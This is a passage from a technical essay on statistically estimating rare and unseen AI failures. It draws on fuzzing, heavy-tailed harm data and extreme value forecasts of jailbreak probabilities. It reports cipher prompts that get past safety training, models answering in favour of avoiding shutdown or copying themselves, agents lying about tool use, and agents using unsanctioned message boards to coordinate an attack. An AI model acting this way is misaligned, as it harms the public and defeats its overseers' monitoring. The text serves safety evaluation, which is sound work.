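Software engineers have used these methods for fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates millions of inputs to try to make other software crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each path through the software's code as a species. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library, which never crashed, and counted the paths that only one input had taken. The last two columns of the table are in events per million inputs.

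| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance of a new path | Rule-of-three bound on crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7.0 | 0.047 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.76 | 0.024 |

An input that causes a new kind of crash also counts as a new species, so Böhme uses the chance of a new path as an upper bound on the chance of such a crash. But he could detect crashes automatically, and for detectable failures the rule of three gives an upper bound about 150 times lower after 12 hours. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for failures that no detector covers.

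Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Most modern fuzzers violate this assumption because they save inputs that reach new code and then vary them. In Böhme's test, the fuzzer covered 83.3% of the code by minute 15, compared with the 71.7% forecast after ten minutes.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts its search, because its chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop far too early, and reaching the intended level of risk could take orders of magnitude longer.

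Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) developed a correction in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*. They shuffle the inputs within short stretches of a test, during which the search changes little. They then estimate the rate of new discoveries for many stretches and extend the trend. This reduced the forecasting error at least tenfold for four of the five programs they tried.

Good-Turing can also overestimate the risk when one input reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2025) give an example in which the hundredth input enters a new part of the program and raises the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one element seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In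 their tests on real software, people who followed the usual estimate would have wasted seven times as much testing time.

AI developers could encounter both errors. When one user discovers a new jailbreak, others try variations, so new failure types may become more common after a discovery. If a single long agent transcript contains 15 types of misbehavior that appear nowhere else, the developer should count that transcript once.

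### What the analogy with species leaves out

The missing mass doesn't measure severity. The 40 types in the example could all be harmless, while the next new type could be an attack on a power grid. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines a version that weights each type's probability by its consequences, but people can't assign a weight to a failure they haven't imagined.

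An analyst could instead add up the damage from the types seen once and divide by *n*. If the 40 types did $100 of damage each, the unseen types would cost an estimated 40 cents per misbehavior. This method is nearly unbiased, for the same reason as the Good-Turing estimate. But suppose one unseen type accounts for 1 in 100 million misbehaviors and does $1 trillion of damage. It adds $10,000 to the expected cost of each misbehavior, yet it has a 99.99% chance of not appearing among the first 10,000.

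The estimate also depends on reviewers recognizing a new type the first time they see it. A biologist can usually tell that an unfamiliar butterfly is a butterfly, but reviewers may mistake an unfamiliar AI failure for normal behavior. OpenAI's threshold of about 0.003% for new behaviors was based on the assumption that its audit might need ten examples of a behavior to notice it. If reviewers miss every type until its tenth appearance, they will never record a type as seen once, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero no matter how many types there are.

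The estimated missing mass also depends on how reviewers divide misbehaviors into types. It is zero if they put all 10,000 misbehaviors into a single type and 100% if they treat every case as its own type. Pal and colleagues show this effect with 1,533 short recordings of human movement from wearable sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The estimated share of activity in categories with too little data rose each time.

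The boundaries between failure types can depend on how the developer intends to use the result. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, calling a failure new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. The missing mass is then the chance of a failure that requires a new fix, which is what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to release a system. A careful reviewer still has to judge whether an existing fix would have worked.

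### Searching without a list

Developers can search for new types of failure by grouping similar conversations automatically and reading the unusual groups. This works better for common failures than for rare ones. If software sorts a billion conversations into 100,000 groups, the average group contains 10,000. A failure that occurred three times will probably end up among thousands of harmless conversations on the same subject, and a reviewer who reads a few examples from each group will miss it.

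An automated auditor, a language model that reads individual conversations and reports anything suspicious, doesn't need a group of similar cases, but its sensitivity to new types is hard to measure. One method is to leave a known type out of the auditor's instructions and check whether it still finds that type. OpenAI's audit passed such a test, but with only one type, calculator hacking. Even if an auditor found ten out of ten types, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be only 74%. More examples of the same types wouldn't raise this bound, because the sample size is the number of types. Known types, like planted failures, may also be easier to notice than unknown ones.

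Auditors who talk to the model themselves and follow up on anything odd can find failures that ordinary users would rarely trigger. But as with an adaptive fuzzer, the number of failure types they find only once doesn't show how often users will encounter something new. For that, the developer needs a random sample of real conversations, or tests with known weights that it can use to correct the estimate.

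### The hypothetical assistant's unforeseen catastrophes

With old versions at half weight, the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate per opportunity was 28%, assuming the monitor would flag half of all catastrophes. Suppose instead that it would flag half of the catastrophes of the kinds its developers had in mind, and 10% of the others.

| Share of catastrophes that are of unforeseen types | Overall sensitivity | Upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity |
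| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% |
| 90% | 14% | 99% |

If half of the catastrophes are unforeseen, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate rises from 28 to 46 per billion conversations. This bound still assumes that one conversation in 10 million is an opportunity. The developer estimated that share by looking for known dangers, but unforeseen catastrophes could arise in conversations it considered harmless.

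The developer can't tell from the record which row of the table is correct. If the assistant's minor misbehaviors had a missing mass of 0.4%, that figure would describe the mix of misbehaviors that reviewers have already confirmed, none of which was a catastrophe. The developer therefore couldn't justify leaving the bound at 28% by using 0.4% as the share of unforeseen catastrophes.

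## When a few events cause most of the harm

Expected harm depends on both the failure rate and the average damage per failure, and a developer can estimate the rate precisely while knowing very little about the average damage. Suppose a developer has found 1,000 failures in a billion interactions. The failure rate is then close to one in a million, with a 95% interval of about 6% either side. Suppose also that one failure in 10,000 does more damage than the other 9,999 together. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 failures include none this severe, in which case their average damage would be less than half the true average.

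### The Pareto distribution

Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed harm with the Pareto distribution. If θ is the smallest amount of damage that counts, the probability that an event does more than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (θ/*x*)^α

Under a power law with exponent α, events ten times as large are 10^α times as rare. If α is 3, they are 1,000 times as rare, so the largest events contribute little to the total harm. If α is 1, they are only ten times as rare, and events that do $1 million to $10 million of damage contribute as much expected harm as events that do $1,000 to $10,000. If α is below 1, each tenfold range of sizes contributes more expected harm than the range below it.

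The mean of the distribution is αθ/(α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite because the contributions of ever larger events add up without limit. The variance depends on squared damage, so it is infinite when α is 2 or less. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, show that a simple calculation can produce an infinite mean. Dividing 1 by a uniform random number between 0 and 1 gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

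If the variance is infinite, the usual error bars are unreliable because they depend on the sample's standard deviation, which one new event can multiply. If the mean is infinite, the sample average never settles. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimates an exponent α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose data a breach exposes, so total losses grow faster than the number of breaches. At α = 0.7, ten times as many breaches expose about 27 times as many people, and the average per breach rises 2.7-fold.

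### Harm beyond the largest event seen

Even when the mean is finite, much of it can come from events larger than any in the data. Events above a size *K* contribute

∫ *x* × αθ^α *x*^(−α−1) d*x* = αθ^α *K*^(1−α) / (α − 1)

where the integral runs from *K* to infinity. Dividing by the mean gives their share of expected harm, (θ/*K*)^(α−1). The largest of *n* events is typically about the size that one event in *n* exceeds. Setting (θ/*K*)^α to 1/*n* gives *K* = θ*n*^(1/α), and the share beyond it is

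*n*^((1−α)/α)

| α | Mean, in multiples of θ | Share beyond the largest of 1,000 events | Share beyond the largest of 1 million events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01% |

At α = 1.1, reducing the unseen share to 1% would take 10²² events.

The calculation uses a single typical size for the largest event. *What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) averages over all the sizes that event could have, which lowers the shares for 1,000 events slightly, to 51% at α = 1.1 and 9% at α = 1.5. It also shows that the chance that the next event exceeds all *n* so far is about 1/*n*, whatever the value of α. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how often to expect a new record, but not how much damage it will do.

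The sample average is correct on average, but it usually falls below the true mean. A few samples contain an enormous event that pulls their average far above the mean, so most of the others must fall below it. With 1,000 events, half of all samples average less than about 55% of the true mean when α = 1.1, and less than 96% when α = 1.5.

An analyst can instead estimate α and calculate the mean from it. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends this because the estimate of α is less noisy than the sample average. A common method, the Hill estimator, takes the *k* largest events, divides each one's size by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. Its standard error is about α/√*k*. If *k* is 100 and the estimate is 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the analyst can't rule out an α of 1 or below, where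 the mean is infinite. Ruling that out with the same estimate would take a *k* of about 465. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1–5% of the data, which means recording between 9,300 and 46,500 events in total.

The mean is also very sensitive to α when α is near 1. It is 7.7 times θ at α = 1.15 and 21 times θ at α = 1.05, and distinguishing between these two values of α takes about 500 tail events.

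### Exponents from terrorism, war and business losses

Researchers have fitted exponents to several kinds of harm. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a database of 13,274 deadly attacks. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) collects 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties and fits the tail to the 331 with more than 25,000.

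Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims for cyber events that hit several organizations at once. They measured each event by its number of victims because claims data don't show the full economic loss. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) covers losses at 89 banks from causes such as fraud and system failures.

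| Harm | Sample | α | Events ten times as large are rarer by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths per terrorist attack | Attacks with at least 10 deaths, 1968–2007 | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 25 |
| Casualties per war | 331 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Victims per cyber event | More than 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| Operational losses at banks | More than 47,000 losses in eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 |

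Clauset and Woodard report an exponent of 2.4, and Henderson and colleagues report 1.74. These are exponents of the probability density, which are exactly 1 higher than α, so readers comparing the original papers need to check which exponent each one reports.

The terrorism exponent implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. The war and cyber exponents imply an infinite mean. So do the exponents for six of the eight lines of banking business, although only two of those six exponents are significantly below 1. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) discusses the implications for banks that have to hold capital against such losses. One line of business with an infinite mean is enough to make the mean for the whole bank infinite. Similarly, a single type of AI failure could dominate a developer's expected harm even if all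 the others had thin tails.

A long time can pass without a large event even if such events have not become less likely. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties started 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, there is a 52% chance that any given 60 years will pass without one, so the decades of relative peace since the mid-twentieth century are weak evidence of a decline.

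Henderson and colleagues use their exponent to reassure insurers. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, with losses of perhaps $200 billion, happens once every 206 years on average. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled versions of the data. It is also a poor guide to expected losses, which depend on size as well as frequency. By their figures, events of at least $2 billion happen every 4.2 years, and events of at least $2 trillion every 906 years. Multiplying each threshold by its frequency gives about $0.5 billion a year for the smaller and $2.2 billion for the larger, so on this model the rarest events add the most to expected losses.

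### Severity data on AI incidents

No public data on AI incidents are good enough to fit such an exponent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, two of the best-known public collections. Those are enough events, but the collections don't record the damage each one did in dollars or deaths. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a standard format that includes severity as an additional field, but defines it only as an incident's level of impact or seriousness.

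MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates severity on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyzed the tracker's 1,498 incidents. They warn that severity information in incident collections is often noisy or missing. They use the ratings only to rank incidents, because nobody knows how much worse a 5 is than a 4.

The Pareto exponent α can't be calculated from these ratings because they don't specify how much more damage a 5 represents than a 1. Of 1,498 incidents, 1,166 are rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten are rated 5. Suppose damage follows a Pareto distribution that starts at a rating of 1. If a rating of 5 means at least ten times as much damage, α is about 2.2. If it means at least 100 times as much, α is about 1.1, and if it means at least 10,000 times as much, α is about 0.5. The ratings are therefore compatible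 with either a finite variance or an infinite mean.

Reporting also distorts the data, because news organizations are more likely to cover large incidents than small ones. If the chance of a report rises with the square root of the damage, the exponent fitted to reported incidents will be 0.5 too low, so a true α of 1.5 will look like 1.0. Developers' logs could avoid this bias, but they usually end before the damage occurs.

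### Weak evidence for power laws

A Pareto tail is a power law, and many claims to have found one rest on poor statistics. Researchers used to plot the number of events against their size on logarithmic scales and draw a straight line through the points. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* criticized this method and proposed stricter tests, which Henderson and colleagues used. In these tests, an analyst fits a power law to the data, measures the largest distance between the two, and then generates artificial datasets from the fitted law. A power law is implausible if fewer than 10% of the artificial datasets lie further from their own best fits than the real data lie from theirs. The analyst also checks whether another distribution fits better.

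The terrorism and cyber data pass the first test, with results of 40% and 52%, but this means only that a power law is plausible. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve, fits both datasets about as well. A log-normal has a finite mean and variance, and beyond some size, events are much rarer than under a power law.

Much of the expected harm can come from events too rare to appear in the data, even if severities don't follow a power law. If severities are log-normal, the most severe 0.1% of events account for a share Φ(σ − 3.09) of expected harm, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of severity and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This share is 2% if σ is 1. It is 46% if σ is 3, which puts about two thirds of events within a factor of 20 of the median. An analyst who rejects the power law therefore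 still has to show that the spread of severities is narrow before concluding that unseen events contribute little harm.

Using several plausible models can also give a useful range of estimates. Clauset and Woodard removed the attacks of September 11, 2001 from their data and used different tail models to estimate the chance of at least one event of that size between 1968 and 2007. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%. The attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event, but even the lowest estimate is too high to call them a freak event.

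### Limits on possible harm

The true mean number of deaths per event is always finite, because no event can kill more people than are alive, but the sample average can still be a poor estimate of it. Suppose α is 1 and an event can kill between one person and 10 billion, slightly more than the world's population. Events that kill 1 to 10 people then contribute a tenth of the expected deaths, as do events that kill 10 to 100, and so on for each of the ten ranges up to 10 billion. A sample of 1,000 events will typically cover only the first three ranges, so 70% of the expected deaths come from events larger than any in the sample.

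Cirillo and Taleb estimated the finite mean for war by stretching the scale until the limit disappeared. If *L* is the smallest number of casualties that counts and *H* the limit of 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, they replaced each number *Y* with

*Z* = *L* − *H* × ln[(*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)]

This transformation hardly changes the casualty figures for past wars. With *L* at 145,000, 73 million casualties become 73.4 million. But 7.1 billion would become about 31 billion, and the transformed value goes to infinity as casualties approach *H*. Cirillo and Taleb could therefore fit an unbounded heavy-tailed distribution to *Z*, convert it back to the original scale and calculate a finite mean.

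When past wars are scaled to the 2015 population, conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties average 17.7 million casualties in the data. The estimated true mean is 36.9 million, or 2.1 times as high. With other thresholds, the ratio is between 1.9 and 2.9. Raising the upper limit on casualties to 9 billion increases the estimated mean only to 40.4 million, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact limit.

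The estimate depends on what happens close to the limit, where there are no data. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) compare their method with cutting the distribution off at *H*, which gives a higher mean than their method when α is below 1. Chen and Wang also warn that imposing a limit on an infinite-mean model can give varying or misleading results.

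Harm may also start growing more slowly long before it reaches a physical limit. Henderson and colleagues mention that during the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, companies that had not yet been hit shut down their computers as the news spread. If people have time to react like this, the largest events could be rarer than a power law predicts.

### Whether smaller events predict catastrophes

Even a well-fitted exponent applies only to events with similar causes. Clauset and Woodard treat terrorist attacks worldwide as the output of a single process, although local conflicts drive individual attacks. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past events alone. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) replies that attack sizes form a surprisingly regular pattern, which suggests that much smaller attacks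 contain information about the largest ones.

Their results support this for terrorism, but the argument is much weaker for AI. An AI catastrophe might come from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, while most recorded incidents involve harms such as fake images or discrimination. If catastrophes have different causes from these incidents, recording a million more of the incidents would not show how large a catastrophe could be. Cirillo and Taleb make a related point about war, which can now spread around the world as ancient wars could not.

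Tail exponents from other fields are therefore poor forecasts for AI, but they are still a useful warning. Harm from wars, earthquakes, nuclear accidents and data breaches has turned out to be heavy-tailed, so a developer who wants to estimate future damage from the average in its records has to explain why AI would be different.

### The hypothetical assistant's expected harm

With conversations from old versions given half weight, the upper bound on the assistant's catastrophe rate was 28 per billion conversations, or 280 catastrophes a year. Suppose a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths. If deaths per catastrophe follow a power law with the same exponent as deaths per terrorist attack, 1.4, the average catastrophe kills 3,500 people, and the upper bound on expected deaths is 980,000 a year.

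With the exponent for war and a limit of 8 billion deaths, the average catastrophe kills about 600,000 people, and the upper bound on expected deaths is roughly 170 million a year. A third of that average comes from the one catastrophe in 40,000 that would kill everybody. The two answers differ by a factor of 170 at the same catastrophe rate, and we can't use the assistant's record to choose between them because it contains no catastrophes.

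### Averages and incident rates

Satisfaction scores reveal almost nothing about this kind of harm. Suppose 10 million users give a chatbot an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, and it then helps one of them commit mass murder. The victims don't rate the conversation, and the user may well give it a 5. Even a rating of 1 would lower the average by less than a millionth of a point.

The number of incidents per million uses is more informative, but it counts a small incident and a disaster equally. Suppose the old version of a system has ten incidents per million uses and the new version has five. The smallest incident costs $1,000 for both versions, but α is 1.5 for the old one and 1.1 for the new one.

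| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| True average cost per incident | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Expected cost per million uses | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Typical estimate from 1,000 incidents | $29,000 | $30,000 |

The new version has half the old version's incident rate and about the same measured cost, but its expected cost is 83% higher. A developer could make this easier to notice by publishing the number of incidents in each size range, such as $1,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $100,000. The number would fall only about 13-fold from one range to the next with the new version, compared with about 32-fold with the old one.

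## Forecasting failures from near-failures

A model that refuses a dangerous request might refuse it every time, or might comply once in 10,000 tries. Either way, the refusal looks the same in a record of failures, but a developer can tell the two cases apart by scoring how close each interaction came to failure. The developer can then extrapolate from the highest scores to estimate how close the worst interaction in a much larger record would come. This method uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels. Unlike fitting the severity of past failures, it doesn't require any failures in the data.

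### Extrapolating the highest scores

Jones and colleagues score each prompt by its elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled reply to the prompt shows a given behavior. The simplest way to measure this is to sample many replies, but that takes millions of samples if the behavior appears in only one reply in a million. In most of their experiments, they instead calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This takes a single pass through the model and works for probabilities far below one in a million. However, it ignores every other wording of the same information, so it understates how likely the model is to give that information.

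Elicitation probabilities range over many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1 in 100 and 0.4 for 1 in 2, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

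ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, which is their forecast for the worst of *n* prompts:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the training of language models, in which errors fall predictably as computation grows. The analogy doesn't prove that the line is straight, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

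On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third of its current size here and with every further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
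| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

If the model answers each of the million prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%, because many prompts that are slightly less likely to cause a failure than the worst one add to the total. The rule of three, applied to the same 1,000 prompts with no failures, gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 expected failures in a million prompts. The forecast of about 0.1 expected failures is much more informative if the line holds beyond the 1,000 prompts.

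### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to get the information. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

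The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to −ln *p* for all the prompts in the test, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The forecasts were off by about 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Many of these large misses probably matter little in practice, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. For example, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁵ for a true value of 10⁻¹¹ is off by a factor of 10,000, but both probabilities are tiny.

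The method also worked for some kinds of misaligned behavior. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

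In all of these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues warn that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may put it to new uses. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, whereas forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion deployment prompts means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

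*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 7,725 prompts (309 questions, each in 25 paraphrases), using 30% of them to forecast the risk in the other 70%. If *F*(τ) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* independent prompts exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts were useful, but the test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split would put paraphrases of almost every question in both.

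### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast error into parts with different causes:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − gap from absent input types

The noise arises because the ten highest scores in a random sample don't fall exactly where the fit assumes. Apart from its scale, the noise has the same distribution for every model. It usually pushes the forecast up. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst score in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This may be why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time.

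The curvature depends on the model. The forecast is too low if very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high if they are less common. If deployment contains a risky kind of input that the test happened to lack, this gap always makes the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these errors using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models they examined, the median forecast from tests of 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

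This result came from a test of only 44 prompts, and the method can also overestimate. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts with one of the models, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores. For a similar offensive-word score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

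### When the sample lacks a kind of input

Suppose that two assistants differ only in how they handle prompts written in a cipher. The first treats them like any other prompts, while the second complies with 90% of them because its safety training never covered ciphers. If one prompt in 20,000 is in a cipher, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million prompts will contain about 50.

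If the test contains no enciphered prompts, both assistants get the same 1,000 scores. Using the line from the earlier table, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts is 1 in 60 for both. This is right for the first assistant, which will cause about 0.1 failures on average. The true figure for the second is 90%, and it will cause about 45 failures. Any formula that uses only these scores must give the same answer for both assistants, so a better curve wouldn't help.

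If ε is the share of prompts that belong to the rare kind, the chance that a test of *m* prompts misses it and a deployment of *N* prompts contains it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

This is about 95% in the example. A developer who wants a 95% chance of including at least one enciphered prompt needs to test about 3/ε prompts, or 60,000. The rule of three therefore limits what the developer can learn about kinds of input, even if it can measure each prompt's elicitation probability exactly.

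### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

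They tested the training on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords outside the training set, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50 before the training and about 2 after it. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

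The highest leak probability also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, so a developer would have little need for a forecast. A gentler version of the method changed the model much less. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. In a simulated maze with traps, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent directly to perform better did.

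The scores can also become misleading once a developer trains on them. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. But in their first runs on the WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved while the models' ordinary replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, so the researchers don't count those runs as evidence.

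The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, and frontier models may behave differently. Training also needs examples of the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Training could fix the cipher problem if the prompts included ciphers, but a developer who has never thought of ciphers may not include any.

### Near-misses in nuclear plants and factories

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analyzed near-misses in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. When a pump fails or a plant loses outside power, analysts use a model of the plant's remaining safeguards to estimate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. If the probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor.

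Suppose 1,000 reactor-years contain no core damage but 50 precursors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage. The expected number of accidents is 50/10,000, or 0.005, which gives an estimate of one per 200,000 reactor-years. The rule of three only excludes rates above one per 333 reactor-years. The precursor estimate is too low, however, if the analysts overlooked a route to core damage or were too optimistic about the safeguards.

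A near-miss can also reveal a specific danger. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and its core survived. In 1979, a similar sequence at Three Mile Island melted part of the core.

Industrial safety has a cruder tradition of predicting serious accidents from minor ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

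The explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 supports the critics. An independent panel found that BP had treated improving injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Those rates mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with the risk of a tower overflowing with flammable liquid.

### When minor AI failures share causes with catastrophes

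A low elicitation probability for a harmful reply is close to a nuclear precursor, because the near-failure and the failure involve the same prompt, model and behavior. For agents, a near-failure may be an early step in the sequence that leads to the failure. OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training for about two months before they used one to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst would still need to estimate the probability that such a board leads to an attack, and no one has a model of an AI agent's remaining safeguards as detailed as those for nuclear plants.

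Counts of unrelated minor failures are more like Heinrich's ratio. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lies about tool use became about three times as common, while help with violent crime fell by about a third. Someone who used the lies as a general warning sign would have expected help with violent crime to rise. But some failures on different subjects share a cause. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also produced misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

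A developer can test whether a minor and a serious failure share a cause by changing the model to reduce the minor failure and then measuring the elicitation probabilities of the serious one. If both become less likely across many prompts and several model versions, the minor failure is a useful warning. If only the minor failure becomes rarer, its count no longer helps forecast the serious one.

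### The hypothetical assistant's near-failures

Suppose the developer replays the 100 opportunities that the monitor read and measures the current version's elicitation probability for each. Suppose also that the ten highest scores lie on the line from the earlier table. The worst of the 100 then has a probability of about one in a billion. The forecast for the worst of next year's 1,000 opportunities is one in a million, and the chance of any catastrophe that year is only slightly higher.

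This forecast looks far better than the 8.6% upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity, which the replay gives if people check every reply and find no failure, but the developer can't use it to lower that bound without evidence that the sample contains every dangerous kind of opportunity. The 100 opportunities came from 20 groups of people and provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, so the sample could be missing a kind that makes up 8.6% of the total. If the assistant always failed on that kind, next year's 1,000 opportunities would lead to about 86 catastrophes, and all 100 scores would be the same.

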